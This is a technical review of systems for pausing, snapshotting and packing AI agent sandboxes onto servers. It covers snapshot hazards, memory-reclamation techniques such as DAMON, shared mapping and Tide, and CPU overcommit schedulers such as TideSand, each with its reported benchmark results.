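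DSec pauses containers and microVMs differently. It freezes a container's processes, allows the kernel to move their memory to disk, and requests that it do so immediately. The paused container still depends on the kernel it started on. To resume it, DSec has the kernel start loading the memory back in the background and then unfreezes the processes. For a microVM, DSec writes the memory and processor state to a snapshot and ends the Firecracker process, so the paused microVM exists only as files. A new process later restores the snapshot. Huang and colleagues don't report how long either kind takes to pause or resume.

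Resuming a rollout takes more than a saved sandbox, because the harness holds the conversation and a record of what the agent has done. DeepSeek used to run the harness inside the GPU job, so losing the GPUs destroyed the harness but not the sandbox. To recover, the training program rebuilt the conversation and went through a log of earlier commands, reusing each recorded result because running a command again could have caused damage. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would have added it twice.

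Starting with its V4.1 model, DeepSeek moved the harness and its tools into a DSec sandbox, with a separate worker container to manage them. The sandbox and worker both run outside the GPU job, so a job that gets its GPUs back can reconnect to the worker and continue without replaying a log. Anthropic moved its harness out of the sandbox for a similar reason. Each company wanted the session's state to survive if the component most likely to disappear did so.

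### Removing the sandbox between actions

If the harness and the important files are outside the sandbox, an operator may not need to save the sandbox's memory. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deletes a sandbox while the agent waits for the model and builds a new one for the next command. The agent keeps its conversation and files, but every process starts afresh.

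Deleting a sandbox is safe only if later commands need nothing that was in its memory. After each action, TenonAgent checks that the conversation and progress are stored outside the sandbox, that the action and every process it started have ended with the result recorded, and that any files later actions need are in designated folders. A background server, an open shell session or a live Python interpreter therefore rules out deletion. The check uses fixed rules, not a language model's judgement, and a sandbox that fails it stays in memory.

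If the sandbox passes, TenonAgent blocks new actions, copies the designated folders to durable storage, and writes a recovery record that links the files to the agent's state and the original image. It deletes the sandbox only after the record is complete, so an earlier failure leaves the sandbox running. If rebuilding fails later, TenonAgent must try again from the record and can't let the agent continue with missing files.

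Even if a sandbox is safe to delete, TenonAgent keeps it while the server has plenty of free memory, unless it predicts a wait long enough to justify the time needed to rebuild it. As memory runs short, it deletes idle sandboxes, starting with those using the most memory. It also estimates how much memory each action will need before starting it, and slows sandboxes whose memory use is growing quickly by withholding processor time.

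In live runs with two Qwen models, an average of 93.4% of the pauses between actions on SWE-bench met the conditions, as did all of the pauses on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks. These shares are high largely because the harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, runs each command in a new shell. DSec keeps shell sessions open between calls, so fewer of its pauses would probably qualify.

TenonAgent deleted sandboxes 397 times in an average SWE-bench run. This freed 33.6 GiB in total, or about 87 MiB per deletion, and deleting and rebuilding the sandboxes took 805 seconds, or about 2 seconds each time. On ScienceAgentBench, each deletion freed about 71 MiB and took about 4.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that responds within a couple of seconds would leave no time for this. The agents solved about as many tasks with TenonAgent as without it.

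TenonAgent's largest gains were on small, crowded machines. With 4 virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, it finished a batch of ScienceAgentBench tasks in 7.9 minutes. Without controls, the batch took 43.4 minutes because sandboxes ran out of memory and had to restart. TenonAgent was also about twice as fast as the best limit on the number of simultaneous agents, which is a fairer comparison. On a machine with twice the processors and memory, it finished a reinforcement learning batch in 9.3 minutes, compared with 9.6 without controls.

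To measure how much deletion contributed, the team turned it off and kept the other controls. The same batch then took 1,845 seconds instead of 1,276, with two memory failures and a timeout. Deletion is therefore most useful to an operator who can't add memory, and less useful where reclaiming idle memory already leaves some spare.

### Copies that are too alike

Sandboxes started from the same snapshot can generate the same "random" numbers, a problem that does not arise when a single sandbox is paused and resumed. Programs generate these numbers by repeatedly transforming a hidden internal state, and every copy of a virtual machine begins with the same state. Two copies may then choose the same encryption key, session token or supposedly unique database identifier. An attacker who controls one copy could predict secrets in another.

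Ustiugov and colleagues point out that copies also share a memory layout. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses so that attackers can't easily find the code or data they want to exploit, but an attacker who learns the layout of one copy knows it for all of them. The researchers suggest making a new snapshot periodically, or rearranging the memory as each copy loads.

A guest can't easily detect that someone has copied it, because everything inside it looks the same as before, so the hypervisor usually signals the change. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier in the guest's memory that changes when the virtual machine is restored or cloned, but not when it is paused, rebooted or moved to another server in the ordinary way. Firecracker writes a new identifier when it resumes a snapshot and notifies the guest. Linux then mixes the identifier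 into its random-number generator. It has supported this since version 5.18 on most PCs and servers, and since version 6.10 on machines that describe their hardware in another format.

This repairs only the kernel's generator. In *#snapsafe*, a conference talk, Amazon engineer Chalios (2022) noted that generators inside other programs, and identifiers they have already created, stay identical after a copy. Amazon's engineers have experimented with a counter that ordinary programs could read to detect a restore. They have also proposed letting programs mark sensitive memory for erasure before a snapshot.

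Until programs widely support such signals, their developers have to avoid the problem themselves. AWS tells customers to create identifiers, keys and other secrets after a microVM starts, not while building its snapshot, and provides a startup hook to replace any that already exist. It also supplies a modified version of the OpenSSL encryption library because the standard one isn't safe to copy in this way. An agent that installs its own software is unlikely to follow this advice, so the platform should at least provide a current kernel and a safe base image.

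Copying processes inside a running virtual machine, as DeltaBox does, gives no such signal, because the virtual machine hasn't been restored and its identifier stays the same. New requests to the kernel's generator still return different numbers, but a library that keeps its generator's state in the process's memory may produce the same sequence in all 64 copies unless it resets itself after a fork.

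### Expired credentials and wrong clocks

A snapshot also saves any access tokens in the sandbox's memory. A token may expire or be revoked before the sandbox resumes, and the agent then gets login failures unrelated to its task. A token that is still valid is a worse problem, because anyone who can read the snapshot file can copy it, even if the running sandbox has since deleted its own copy. An operator can avoid both problems by keeping credentials out of the sandbox or by supplying new ones after each restore.

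A restored virtual machine may also have the wrong time. If it resumes from a snapshot after three hours, its clock can be three hours slow until something corrects it. Until then, the guest may reject a newly issued security certificate because its start date appears to be in the future, and build tools that compare file times may rebuild too much or too little. Even a machine that never stops needs regular correction, because the processor counter it uses to measure time varies in speed by about 50 parts per million, or around four seconds a day. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* defines a device through which the hypervisor helps the guest correct its clock.

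Chalios (2025), *[RFC PATCH 1/2] ptp* proposes a change to Linux that adds a counter to VMClock to distinguish restoring a snapshot from moving a live machine. Both disturb the clock, but only a restored machine also needs new identifiers, connections and random numbers.

Correcting the clock doesn't help a command that was running when the sandbox paused. If a test measures its time limit by the ordinary clock, the pause counts towards the limit, and the test fails on resumption even though the code is correct. DSec's containers face the same risk, because the kernel's clock keeps running while their processes are frozen. A training harness could avoid scoring such failures as the model's mistakes by waiting for the current command to finish before pausing.

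### What a rollback can't undo

A snapshot restores only the sandbox. If the agent has sent an email, pushed code to GitHub or changed a record in a remote database, a rollback does not undo those actions. The restored agent also has no record of them, so it may repeat them. In a tree search, several branches could each send an email about a repair that the search later discards.

Repeating some requests does no harm. Dong and colleagues note that after a restore, DeltaBox can resend a request to the model or download a package again. For a database write, they say, the remote service has to cooperate. It could hold the change in a transaction until the search has chosen a branch, or provide a second operation that cancels the first. The agent's platform could also delay all outgoing changes until the search has chosen a branch, but only if the agent doesn't need the service's reply to decide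 what to do next.

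## Reclaiming memory from idle sandboxes

Pausing or deleting a sandbox frees nearly all of its memory, but restoring the sandbox can take seconds, and most of an agent's waits are short. In sampled traces from two of Amazon's training campaigns, Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action. To reach high density, an operator therefore has to recover memory from live sandboxes that may receive a command at any moment.

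### Why memory stays occupied

A sandbox uses two main kinds of memory. Anonymous memory holds a program's own data, such as the objects in a Python session, and has no copy in a file on disk. File memory is the page cache, which the kernel can discard because it can read the files again.

Suppose the agent fixing the date bug has just run the test suite. When the test runner exits, the kernel immediately frees the runner's anonymous memory. The harness, the shell and any server the agent started are still running, so they keep theirs. The files the tests read stay in the page cache.

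This does little harm in a container, because the host's kernel manages all the memory and can give the test runner's old pages to another container and drop cached files when memory runs short. A microVM has its own kernel, whose records the host can't read. Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of waste that result.

One source of reclaimable memory is duplicated file data. When a guest reads a file from its virtual disk, the host's kernel keeps the blocks in its page cache, and the guest's kernel keeps a second copy in its own. Each additional microVM that reads the file adds another copy. DeepSeek's Python containers read about 360 MB of files each. If 500 microVMs did the same, the guests' copies would fill 180 GB, about an eighth of the 1.5 TB in one of DeepSeek's test servers.

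The other is free memory that never goes back to the host. The host supplies each page of a guest's memory when the guest first touches it, but does not take the page back when the guest stops using it. After a program exits, the guest's kernel marks the program's pages as free, but the host still counts them as in use. A microVM that needed 2 GB for a test run can therefore occupy 2 GB until it shuts down, even if it needs only 300 MB after the run.

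Callers usually request more memory than their sandboxes need, so a guest's kernel rarely runs short and keeps old files cached. This waste persists because the median microVM lives for 15 minutes. In effect, each microVM keeps occupying host memory equal to its highest use so far. Per-call limits, like those in Zheng and colleagues' controller, can cap a burst but don't free the memory an idle guest already occupies.

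### Ballooning and free-page reporting

The oldest method is a balloon driver, which runs inside the guest and requests memory from the guest's kernel without using it. The driver reports the pages it received to the hypervisor, which releases the physical memory behind them. Inflating the balloon leaves the guest with less memory, so its kernel has to drop cached files. Deflating the balloon returns the memory to the guest.

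Wu and colleagues argue that no fixed balloon size is safe for an agent's microVM. A balloon sized for a waiting harness leaves too little memory for the next test run, so the guest's kernel has to search for pages to free while the tests stall or fail. They make the same objection to virtio-mem, a newer device that removes memory from a running guest. Faster resizing doesn't solve this, because the controller has no measure of how much memory a tool needs until the tool starts to use it. A harness could signal the host to deflate the balloon fully before every tool call, but if the host relies on signals from the harness, it could use them for more than resizing.

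Free-page reporting uses the same virtual device but needs no target size. The guest periodically scans its list of free memory and reports the free blocks to the hypervisor, which tells the host's kernel to release them. The guest's capacity doesn't change. If a program later touches one of those pages, the host supplies a new one, as it did the first time.

By default, the guest reports only free blocks of 2 MB, which is 512 neighbouring pages of 4 KB. A single page in use prevents the host from reclaiming any of its block. If 1% of a guest's pages were in use and scattered at random, only about 0.6% of its 2 MB blocks would be entirely free (0.99^512). Real programs allocate memory in clumps, so the actual share is much higher, but a guest can still have a lot of free memory and little to report. An operator can reduce the block size with a kernel parameter, but the guest then reports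 more often.

### Finding cold file pages

Free-page reporting also doesn't reclaim memory that holds cached files, because the guest's kernel counts that memory as in use. DeepSeek therefore pairs it with DAMON, a part of Linux that estimates which areas of memory are no longer being accessed.

DAMON detects memory use through the "accessed" bit in each page table entry, which the processor sets when a program uses the page. DAMON clears the bit and later checks whether the processor has set it again. A 4 GB guest has about a million pages, and checking them all would take a lot of processor time, so DAMON groups neighbouring pages into regions and samples one page from each. It splits and merges regions as it runs to keep pages with similar use together.

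In DeepSeek's microVMs, DAMON finds file pages that no program has accessed for longer than a set time, and the guest's kernel evicts them. The kernel's allocator merges neighbouring free pages into larger blocks, and once a block reaches 2 MB, free-page reporting returns it to the host. If a program needs an evicted page again, the guest has to do one extra read, which is usually local because DSec keeps any pieces of a writable disk it has fetched from 3FS on the server's own disk.

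As DeepSeek uses it, DAMON evicts only file pages, so an idle harness or a live Python session keeps all of its anonymous memory.

### Sharing one copy of read-only files

Mapping files directly into each guest prevents duplicate cached copies from forming, whereas eviction removes them after they have gone cold. The hypervisor uses a virtual device called virtio-pmem to present a disk image to the guest as persistent memory, which is storage that a processor can read like ordinary memory. The guest's file system then uses a Linux feature called DAX (direct access) to skip the guest's page cache. When a program opens a Python library, the processor reads the library's bytes straight from the host's page cache, so every microVM on the server reads the same copy. A compressed file would presumably lose this benefit, because the guest would have to decompress it into its own memory first.

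This arrangement suits DeepSeek unusually well. In one week its microVMs used 53,590 task-specific workspaces but only two base images, so hundreds of guests on a server are likely to read the same system files. A service with hundreds of base images would have fewer files to share.

One drawback of shared mapping is that the guest's kernel keeps a 64-byte record for every 4 KB page of the device, whether or not a program ever reads that page. These records take up ordinary guest memory equal to 1/64 of the device's size, so a 4 GB device needs 64 MB of records and a 128 GB device needs 2 GB. If 800 microVMs each had a 128 GB device, the records would need 1.6 TB, more than the server has.

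First reads are also slower with DAX, because the program can stop at each page it hasn't used before while the host maps it and, if necessary, fetches the data. With an ordinary virtual disk, the guest's kernel reads ahead and groups its requests.

DeepSeek therefore uses shared mapping for the read-only base images and toolkits, which are comparatively small and common to many guests. It uses DAMON and free-page reporting for the larger writable disks. Both are existing Linux features, and Huang and colleagues did not need to change the kernel.

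### DeepSeek's four-way test

The team ran a real agent-training workload on its test cluster with four versions of Firecracker: one with neither technique, two with one technique each, and one with both.

| Configuration | Effect on host memory, compared with neither technique |
|---|---|
| Shared mapping | Peak fell by 40.2% |
| DAMON with free-page reporting | Peak hardly changed; total over time fell by 21.2% |
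| Both | Lowest overall consumption |

The first percentage compares the peak memory use of each run. The second adds up memory use over the whole run, so a server that uses 100 GB for ten minutes counts the same as one that uses 50 GB for twenty. The peak probably stayed the same because DAMON acts only after pages have gone cold, and a burst of sandboxes can reach its peak before then.

Peak memory use determines how many sandboxes an operator can safely admit when they all start together, as they do in training. A 40.2% lower peak would let a server hold about 1.7 times as many microVMs if memory were the only limit. Lower memory use over time helps when jobs overlap, because a second job can use the memory that the first no longer needs. With DeepSeek's large bursts, I expect the lower peak to help more.

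Shared mapping also raised peak CPU use from 26.5% to 41.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that slower first reads account for part of this. They advise operators who are short of CPU to use free-page reporting alone and keep the ordinary virtual disk. The increase looks acceptable where memory is the tighter limit, since running 1.7 times as many microVMs would bring the peak to about 70% if it rose in proportion. On servers already close to full CPU use, shared mapping could slow every sandbox at the start of a burst.

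### Swapping out anonymous memory

An idle program's anonymous memory must be saved elsewhere before another sandbox can use the space. Swapping writes it to disk and reads it back when the program next accesses it. DSec does this for containers whose training job has lost its GPUs. It can swap out all of their anonymous memory because these waits are long and the training program announces them.

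Between tool calls, the host gets no signal about which pages a sandbox still needs, and its kernel swaps out the least recently used pages first. Wu and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't distinguish between two kinds of idle page. A harness waiting for the model has pages it still needs. A test runner that has exited leaves pages that will never be read again, but the host has no record that the guest has freed them. Swapping out the test runner's pages writes useless data to disk. Swapping out the harness's pages is worthwhile only if the wait lasts longer than writing them out and reading them back.

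A bad guess slows the tool call or the harness. As with restoring a snapshot, reading memory back one page at a time is far slower than reading it in one pass, so a system that knows when the next call is coming can avoid most of the delay. TideSand gets that warning from the model's response and swaps only when the server is short of memory.

### Tide

Wu and colleagues built Tide to use information that the harness already has and the host lacks: when the harness starts waiting for the model, when it launches a tool and when that tool finishes. Tide passes these events to the hypervisor and identifies the exact memory that each one concerns.

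To make that possible, Tide changes where the guest places pages in memory. An ordinary guest kernel places them without regard to how long each program will need them, so a single 2 MB stretch can hold part of the harness, part of a finished test run and part of the kernel. The host tries to map guest memory in 2 MB huge pages because one table entry then covers what would otherwise take 512, which shortens the double address translation that every virtual machine needs. When only part of a huge page is still needed, the host can either break it into 4 KB pages to release the rest, which slows whatever still uses it, or keep it whole and waste the memory that is no longer needed.

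Tide separates memory by lifetime into regions that Wu and colleagues call arenas. The harness and any long-running services share one arena, H. Each tool call gets a new arena, T, which any processes it starts inherit. Each arena has its own 2 MB blocks, so the host can release a finished tool's memory in whole huge pages without touching the harness's memory. The blocks take up no host memory until a program uses them.

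A harness that has been swapped out can't receive the model's reply. Tide therefore adds a small program named Anchor, which runs in the guest outside both arenas and handles the harness's communication with the model and its tools. One turn works as follows:

1. The harness passes its model request to Anchor, which sends it on. If the reply doesn't arrive within a short grace period, Anchor suspends the harness and asks the hypervisor to swap out arena H.
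2. When the model finishes its reasoning and begins its answer, Anchor asks the hypervisor to start reading H back. The hypervisor restores only the blocks that it expects the harness to need first.
3. If the model requests a tool, Anchor creates an arena T and starts the tool in it. The harness may be swapped out again while the tool runs. Short commands such as `ls` and `pwd` skip this step, because setting up an arena would cost more than it saved.
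4. Anchor collects the tool's output in its own memory. When the tool and every process it started have exited, the guest's kernel checks that nothing is still attached to T, and the hypervisor discards the region without writing it to disk.

An agent may launch sub-agents that share H, so Anchor counts each one's outstanding calls and suspends the harness only when all of them are waiting. Because the guest's capacity never shrinks, a test run can use as much memory as before.

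Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six Terminal-Bench tasks with three harnesses and measured each harness's memory use on the host, added up over the run.

| Harness | Memory saved | Extra harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

The baseline already used free-page reporting, so these savings are in addition to what that saves. The extra time came from the harness waiting for pages from disk. In a separate test of offline tasks from SkillsBench, which included video processing and data analysis, the six tasks that normally took more than a second finished within 1.7% of their usual time.

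Wu and colleagues subtracted the memory already in use when each replay began, so their percentage savings are larger than the share of a microVM's total memory that an operator would recover. The test is also small, with one recorded run for each combination of task and harness.

Nearly all the saving appears to come from swapping out the harness. The tools in these tasks used little memory, which is also why HyperAlloc, an earlier system that lets the hypervisor take free guest pages directly, stayed within 3% of the baseline. Discarding a tool's arena should matter most after large test runs like those Zheng and colleagues measured, which added hundreds of megabytes or more, but this test provides little evidence of that. An operator who runs the harness outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does, would have little in H to swap and would save much less memory. DeepSeek now runs its harness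 in a sandbox, so Tide would suit it better.

Disk traffic could be a harder problem at high density. Claude Code uses about 185 MB of memory, so if 500 agents on a server each swapped it out every 20 seconds, the disks would have to write about 4.6 GB per second and read nearly as much back. Most single solid-state disks can't sustain that. Wu and colleagues report no run in which many microVMs swapped to the same disk. A longer grace period or swapping only when memory is short would reduce the traffic, but would also save less memory.

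### Compressing and sharing similar sandboxes

Compressing pages in memory avoids the disk. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (2021) describes zram, which is built into Linux. When the kernel needs to swap out a page, it compresses the page and keeps the result in memory. Restoring the page takes processor time but no disk read. Compression saves less memory than swapping to disk, because a page that compresses to half its size still takes up half a page. Pages that barely compress stay uncompressed.

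An ordinary compressor compresses each page on its own, so it can't exploit the similarity between sandboxes. Suppose 100 sandboxes start from the same snapshot, and each changes a few bytes in a page that holds a loaded Python library. The 100 versions of the page are almost the same, but an ordinary compressor stores each separately. A compressor that can refer to the original page needs to store only the differences.

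AgentZip, described in *Memory Compression for High-Fanout Agent Sandboxes* (2026), applies this idea to servers where many sandboxes start from the same image. According to Li and colleagues, it looks for data repeated between a sandbox and its template and between sandboxes. It compresses memory while the agent waits for the model and fetches pages back early to shorten the stall when the agent resumes. Like Tide, it uses the phase of the agent's loop as a signal, but it also uses the similarity between sandboxes.

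Compressing a sandbox's memory while it waits for the model keeps the compression from competing with that sandbox's own tool calls, but it takes processor time from other sandboxes that are running theirs. On a server with a dozen sandboxes per core, that could cancel part of the gain. In a comparison of several sandbox systems, Li and colleagues don't list preserving tool-call times among AgentZip's explicit aims.

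Other systems share identical pages without compressing them. *VenusRL* (2026) describes a training system in which sandboxes in a group start from one snapshot and run nearly the same setup code. The system connects each sandbox to the shared pages at creation, before any program can cause a duplicate. The first sandbox to touch a page loads it for the whole group. As with `fork`, a sandbox gets its own copy of a page only when it writes to that page.

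Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, do something similar for containers that branch from a running one, letting the branches share any memory they haven't changed. The platform in *Transparently Share Serverless Execution Environments Across Different Functions and Nodes* (2025) uses memory templates for agents in both containers and virtual machines. Li and colleagues note that it can keep the templates in a memory pool outside the individual server.

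Sharing works best just after sandboxes start and becomes less effective as they change their pages. It also depends on many sandboxes starting from the same state. Amazon's training runs would benefit from sharing because they create hundreds of sandboxes from each image. At DeepSeek, the median microVM image serves one sandbox per task, so most of the similarity is in the base images, which shared mapping already captures. Sharing and compression are also a security risk where tenants don't trust one another, because the time a memory access takes can reveal something about another tenant's data.

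### What each method must know, and what it changes

The methods differ in where their information comes from, how much software an operator must modify to supply it, and how much harm a mistake causes.

| Method | Information it uses | What has to change | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-page reporting | Guest's list of free pages | Settings | None, since the pages really are free |
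| DAMON | Recent use of file pages | Guest settings | One more file read |
| Shared mapping | Which read-only files guests have in common | Disk type and guest settings | Page records for files nobody shares |
| Host swapping | Recent use of all pages | Swap space on the host | A program waits for the disk |
| Tide | Phase of the agent's loop | Guest kernel, hypervisor and harness | The harness waits for the disk |
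| *VenusRL* | Which sandboxes share a snapshot | How the kernel maps guest memory | Little sharing |

Access patterns are the easiest information to get, since the kernel and processor already record them for any program. They are also the least precise, because they show only past use. A page last used a minute ago might belong to a dead process or to a harness about to resume. This distinction hardly matters for cached files, because the kernel can read them again, but it matters a great deal for anonymous memory, which Tide handles differently.

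Knowing the agent's phase removes much of that uncertainty, but some component has to report it. Tide modifies the guest's kernel, Firecracker and each harness, and an operator would have to maintain those changes as the software changes. That seems realistic for a company that builds its own harness, but hardly for a service whose customers bring theirs. TideSand gets a similar signal with less modification by watching the traffic between harness and model through a proxy, so the harness needs only a new address for the model. A proxy can't tell which pages belong to a finished tool, though, so it can guide swapping but can't replace Tide's separate arenas.

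Using similarity between sandboxes to reclaim memory requires only a record of which ones started from the same files or snapshot, without any prediction of what the agent will do. The operator of a training platform usually has that record already, because the training program requests sandboxes in groups.

Free-page reporting is the natural first choice for an operator of microVMs because it never takes memory that the guest still needs. Shared mapping is the next choice if the guests use a few common base images and the server has spare CPU. Tide and AgentZip target the remaining anonymous memory, so their extra complexity is justified mainly when idle harnesses and Python sessions use a large part of the server's memory. If an agent's state is entirely in files, deleting the sandbox, as TenonAgent does, recovers more memory than any of these methods.

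## Sharing processor time without distorting results

Reclaiming memory lets an operator fit more sandboxes on a server, where they all compete for the same cores. A tool call that waits for processor time usually returns the right answer, only later. The delay is a problem when running time affects the result, as with a test that has a time limit or an agent trying to make a program faster.

### Two sandboxes on one core

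Li and colleagues, who built TideSand, explain overcommit with two sandboxes that each need one core every other second and wait for the model in between. If each sandbox has its own core, both cores are idle half the time. If the busy seconds alternate, one core can serve both sandboxes without slowing either. If they coincide, the kernel divides the core between the sandboxes, and each second of work takes two seconds. If the busy seconds fall at random, both sandboxes need the core at the same time a quarter of the time.

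Pooling more sandboxes and more cores makes shortages rarer if the bursts are small and independent. Suppose 100 sandboxes share 16 cores, and each uses one core for 10% of the time. They need 10 cores on average, and by the binomial formula they need more than 16 only about 2% of the time. If each sandbox instead uses eight cores at once for 1.25% of the time, the average is still 10 cores, but the server runs short whenever three or more sandboxes are busy together, which happens about 13% of the time.

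Agents' bursts of CPU use are often large and correlated. AlgoTune's sandboxes, for example, peak far above their average CPU use. Huang and colleagues describe DeepSeek's sandboxes as going through set-up, tool calls and final tests, with CPU use concentrated in set-up and sometimes rising again during the tests. Sandboxes from one training batch start together, so their set-up phases coincide.

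The simplest overcommit policy checks the server's load only once, admitting a new sandbox if measured CPU and memory use are below a threshold. DSec's check on each server works roughly this way. But a sandbox may not start its heaviest command until many minutes later. Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, instead gives each one a guaranteed amount of CPU and a higher maximum, which the sandbox can reach only when the server has spare cores.

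### Priority and core scheduling at DeepSeek

Some of DeepSeek's agents play games with a fixed time for each move, so a slow processor can make them lose. To protect them, DSec classes their sandboxes as latency-sensitive and the others as best-effort. Best-effort sandboxes get Linux's idle priority, so they yield the processor whenever a latency-sensitive process is ready to run.

Priority determines only which process gets a hardware thread. Under SMT, the kernel's scheduler can put a chess engine on one thread of a core and a best-effort compiler on the other. Priority doesn't apply because they aren't competing for the same thread, but they still slow each other down.

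DSec's second level of protection is core scheduling, a Linux feature that lets the operator group processes and allows only processes from the same group to share a physical core. While the chess engine runs on one thread, the scheduler keeps best-effort work off the core's other thread, even if that leaves it idle. Core scheduling also helps prevent data leaks between sandboxes.

Huang and colleagues ran a chess-playing agent alongside best-effort work that used 10% to 50% of the server's capacity. At 50%, each step of the chess agent took 45.2% longer than it did alone. Idle priority alone improved this by at most 3.4%. Adding core scheduling kept the delay close to zero at low load and limited it to 17.3% at 50%.

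Priority probably had so little effect because a half-busy server has free hardware threads, so the chess agent rarely had to wait for one. If a move normally takes 8 seconds and the limit is 10, the move would take 11.6 seconds without protection, causing the agent to lose, and 9.4 seconds with both protections.

The remaining delay comes from resources that all the cores share. A processor lowers its clock speed when many cores are busy. Cores also compete for memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor) and for the last-level cache, the largest store of recently used data on the chip. DeepSeek considers this delay tolerable and doesn't limit each sandbox's memory bandwidth.

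DSec groups processes by class, so two latency-sensitive sandboxes can apparently still share a core, and best-effort sandboxes are not protected from one another. The scheme works best when few sandboxes are latency-sensitive and the rest can wait.

### A resource group for each tool call

A sandbox's needs change from one command to the next, so a single class for the whole sandbox can't match them. Zheng and colleagues' AgentCgroup controller sets limits for each tool call, without changes to the harness. When an agent runs a shell command, a small wrapper creates a child cgroup inside the sandbox's cgroup, moves the command into it, and records the command's running time and peak memory. The wrapper removes the child cgroup when the command exits.

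The controller enforces its limits inside the kernel using eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, checked programs into the running kernel. An ordinary monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to receive a warning, process it and write a new limit. Zheng and colleagues saw memory use grow by as much as 3 GB per second. At that rate, a command can take another 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay.

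If a command exceeds its soft memory limit, AgentCgroup makes it pause each time it requests more memory. If the shortage gets worse, AgentCgroup freezes the command instead of killing it, so the agent keeps its work. AgentCgroup also uses a program in the CPU scheduler to give priority to urgent tool calls.

The agent can also help by setting a variable before a command to declare whether it will need a lot of memory. The wrapper then chooses the soft limit accordingly. If the controller throttles a command so much that it can't recover, or the kernel kills it, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output that gives the peak memory and suggests a smaller job. The agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

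That makes sense for a user's coding session but is awkward in an evaluation, because the agent's approach, and therefore its score, would depend partly on what other sandboxes on the server were doing.

In a small published test, Zheng and colleagues replayed memory use from recorded agent tasks at 50 times normal speed on a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. One high-priority task and two low-priority ones needed a combined peak of about 1,233 MB. With only 1,100 MB available and no controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority tasks. With the controller, all three finished, and the high-priority task took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB available, the controller cut the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority task's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

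The experiment tested the memory controls but not the CPU controls, and no live agent gave hints or reacted to messages. It also needed kernel patches that the Linux maintainers had not yet accepted.

### Delaying a call instead of slowing it

An agent can't tell a delayed model response from a slow model, so TideSand waits before starting a tool call if the server is busy. The call then runs at full speed. A delay during the call would affect what the agent measures.

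Li and colleagues measure tool-call fidelity by running time alone. They run each recorded call five times on a server that reserves every sandbox's full resources, and take the slowest run as the reference. A call in the shared sandbox counts as faithful if it takes less than 1.1 times as long as the reference. The fidelity score is the share of calls that pass, excluding those with a reference time under one second.

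TideSand starts a heavy tool call only if

U + P + r ≤ αC,

where C is the number of cores, U is the CPU use that TideSand currently measures, and r is the amount it reserves for the new call. P covers calls that started in the last 10 seconds and are not yet using all they reserved. The constant α is 0.7, which leaves 30% of the cores as a margin for bad predictions. Memory bandwidth has to pass a similar test, with a limit of 80%.

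TideSand predicts r from the sandbox's own history. It smooths CPU use over about 10 seconds, records the peak of each heavy call, and takes the largest of the last three peaks. If that peak is at least half of the sandbox's CPU limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit so that a program able to use all its cores will get them.

The researchers' tests used 56 cores, so αC is 39.2. If sandboxes are using 28 cores, and a call that started two seconds ago reserved 8 but is using only 3 so far, then U is 28 and P is 5. The next call comes from a sandbox with a limit of 8 cores and recent peaks of 2.5, 5 and 3. The prediction is 5, which is more than half the limit, so r is 8. The call has to wait because U + P + r is 41, which exceeds 39.2.

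A later call needs only 2 cores because its sandbox's recent peaks were 1, 2 and 1.5. Its total is 35, so TideSand starts it first. After the earlier calls reach their full use and one finishes, U might be 30 and P might be 0. The waiting call's total is then 38, so it starts.

P matters most when several model responses arrive together. Without it, the 8-core call would have passed with a total of 36. Three such calls arriving before the next measurement would all have passed, and together with the earlier calls they would have needed 57 cores when only 56 were available.

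TideSand's proxy between the harness and the model passes on the model's text as it arrives, but when a tool call begins, it holds back the rest of the response until the scheduler has room. It passes on file reads and edits without waiting.

This hides the delay from the agent but still adds to wall-clock time. If a benchmark limits the total time for a task, time spent in the queue could use up the agent's allowance unless the harness subtracts it. Very large calls might also wait a long time while smaller ones run ahead of them.

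**Early swap-in.** When memory use passes 90%, TideSand picks sandboxes that are waiting for the model, largest first, and asks the kernel to move 80% of their memory to disk. When a response with a tool call reaches the proxy, TideSand starts reading that memory back before the harness receives the call. If the call has to queue for CPU, the read overlaps with that wait.

Several calls may use more resources than predicted at once. TideSand therefore saves the state of a few sandboxes before calls that could cause a spike, if saving is quick compared with the call. If CPU use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, it stops the saved calls that have most exceeded their reservations, restores their sandboxes, and reruns the calls when there is room. In the tests, TideSand saved sandboxes for at most 2.9% of calls and rolled back at most 0.44%, with a CPU overhead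 below 2%. Rollback can't undo changes outside the sandbox.

### What TideSand gained

Li and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on AlgoTune, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science. They recorded each agent's run once, then replayed the model's responses while actually running the tools, so that they tested every policy on the same commands.

TideSand had similar fidelity to strict reservation, which admits a sandbox only if its full allocation is free, but completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour. Its fidelity was 7–44% higher than that of simpler overcommit policies with similar throughput. Some overcommit policies completed more calls than TideSand, but with lower fidelity.

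Strict reservation is an easy baseline to beat on throughput, because only seven AlgoTune sandboxes fit on 56 cores at 8 cores each, and they spend much of their time waiting for the model. Operators who already pack servers densely will find the comparison with other overcommit policies more useful.

The researchers also tested a version of AgentCgroup, whose fidelity ranged from 52% to 84%. This was not a full test of Zheng and colleagues' design, because the version ran outside the kernel, applied its limits to whole sandboxes, and simulated the agent's reaction to feedback. But AgentCgroup also slows calls that are already running, which lowers its score on this measure.

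The task scores are the clearest evidence that contention matters. The researchers took the final programs that Sonnet had written for AlgoTune, rescored them under each policy, and compared the 32 scores with those from a strict run.

| Policy | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Overcommit | +77% | 278% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Strict reservation, repeated | +1% | 5% |

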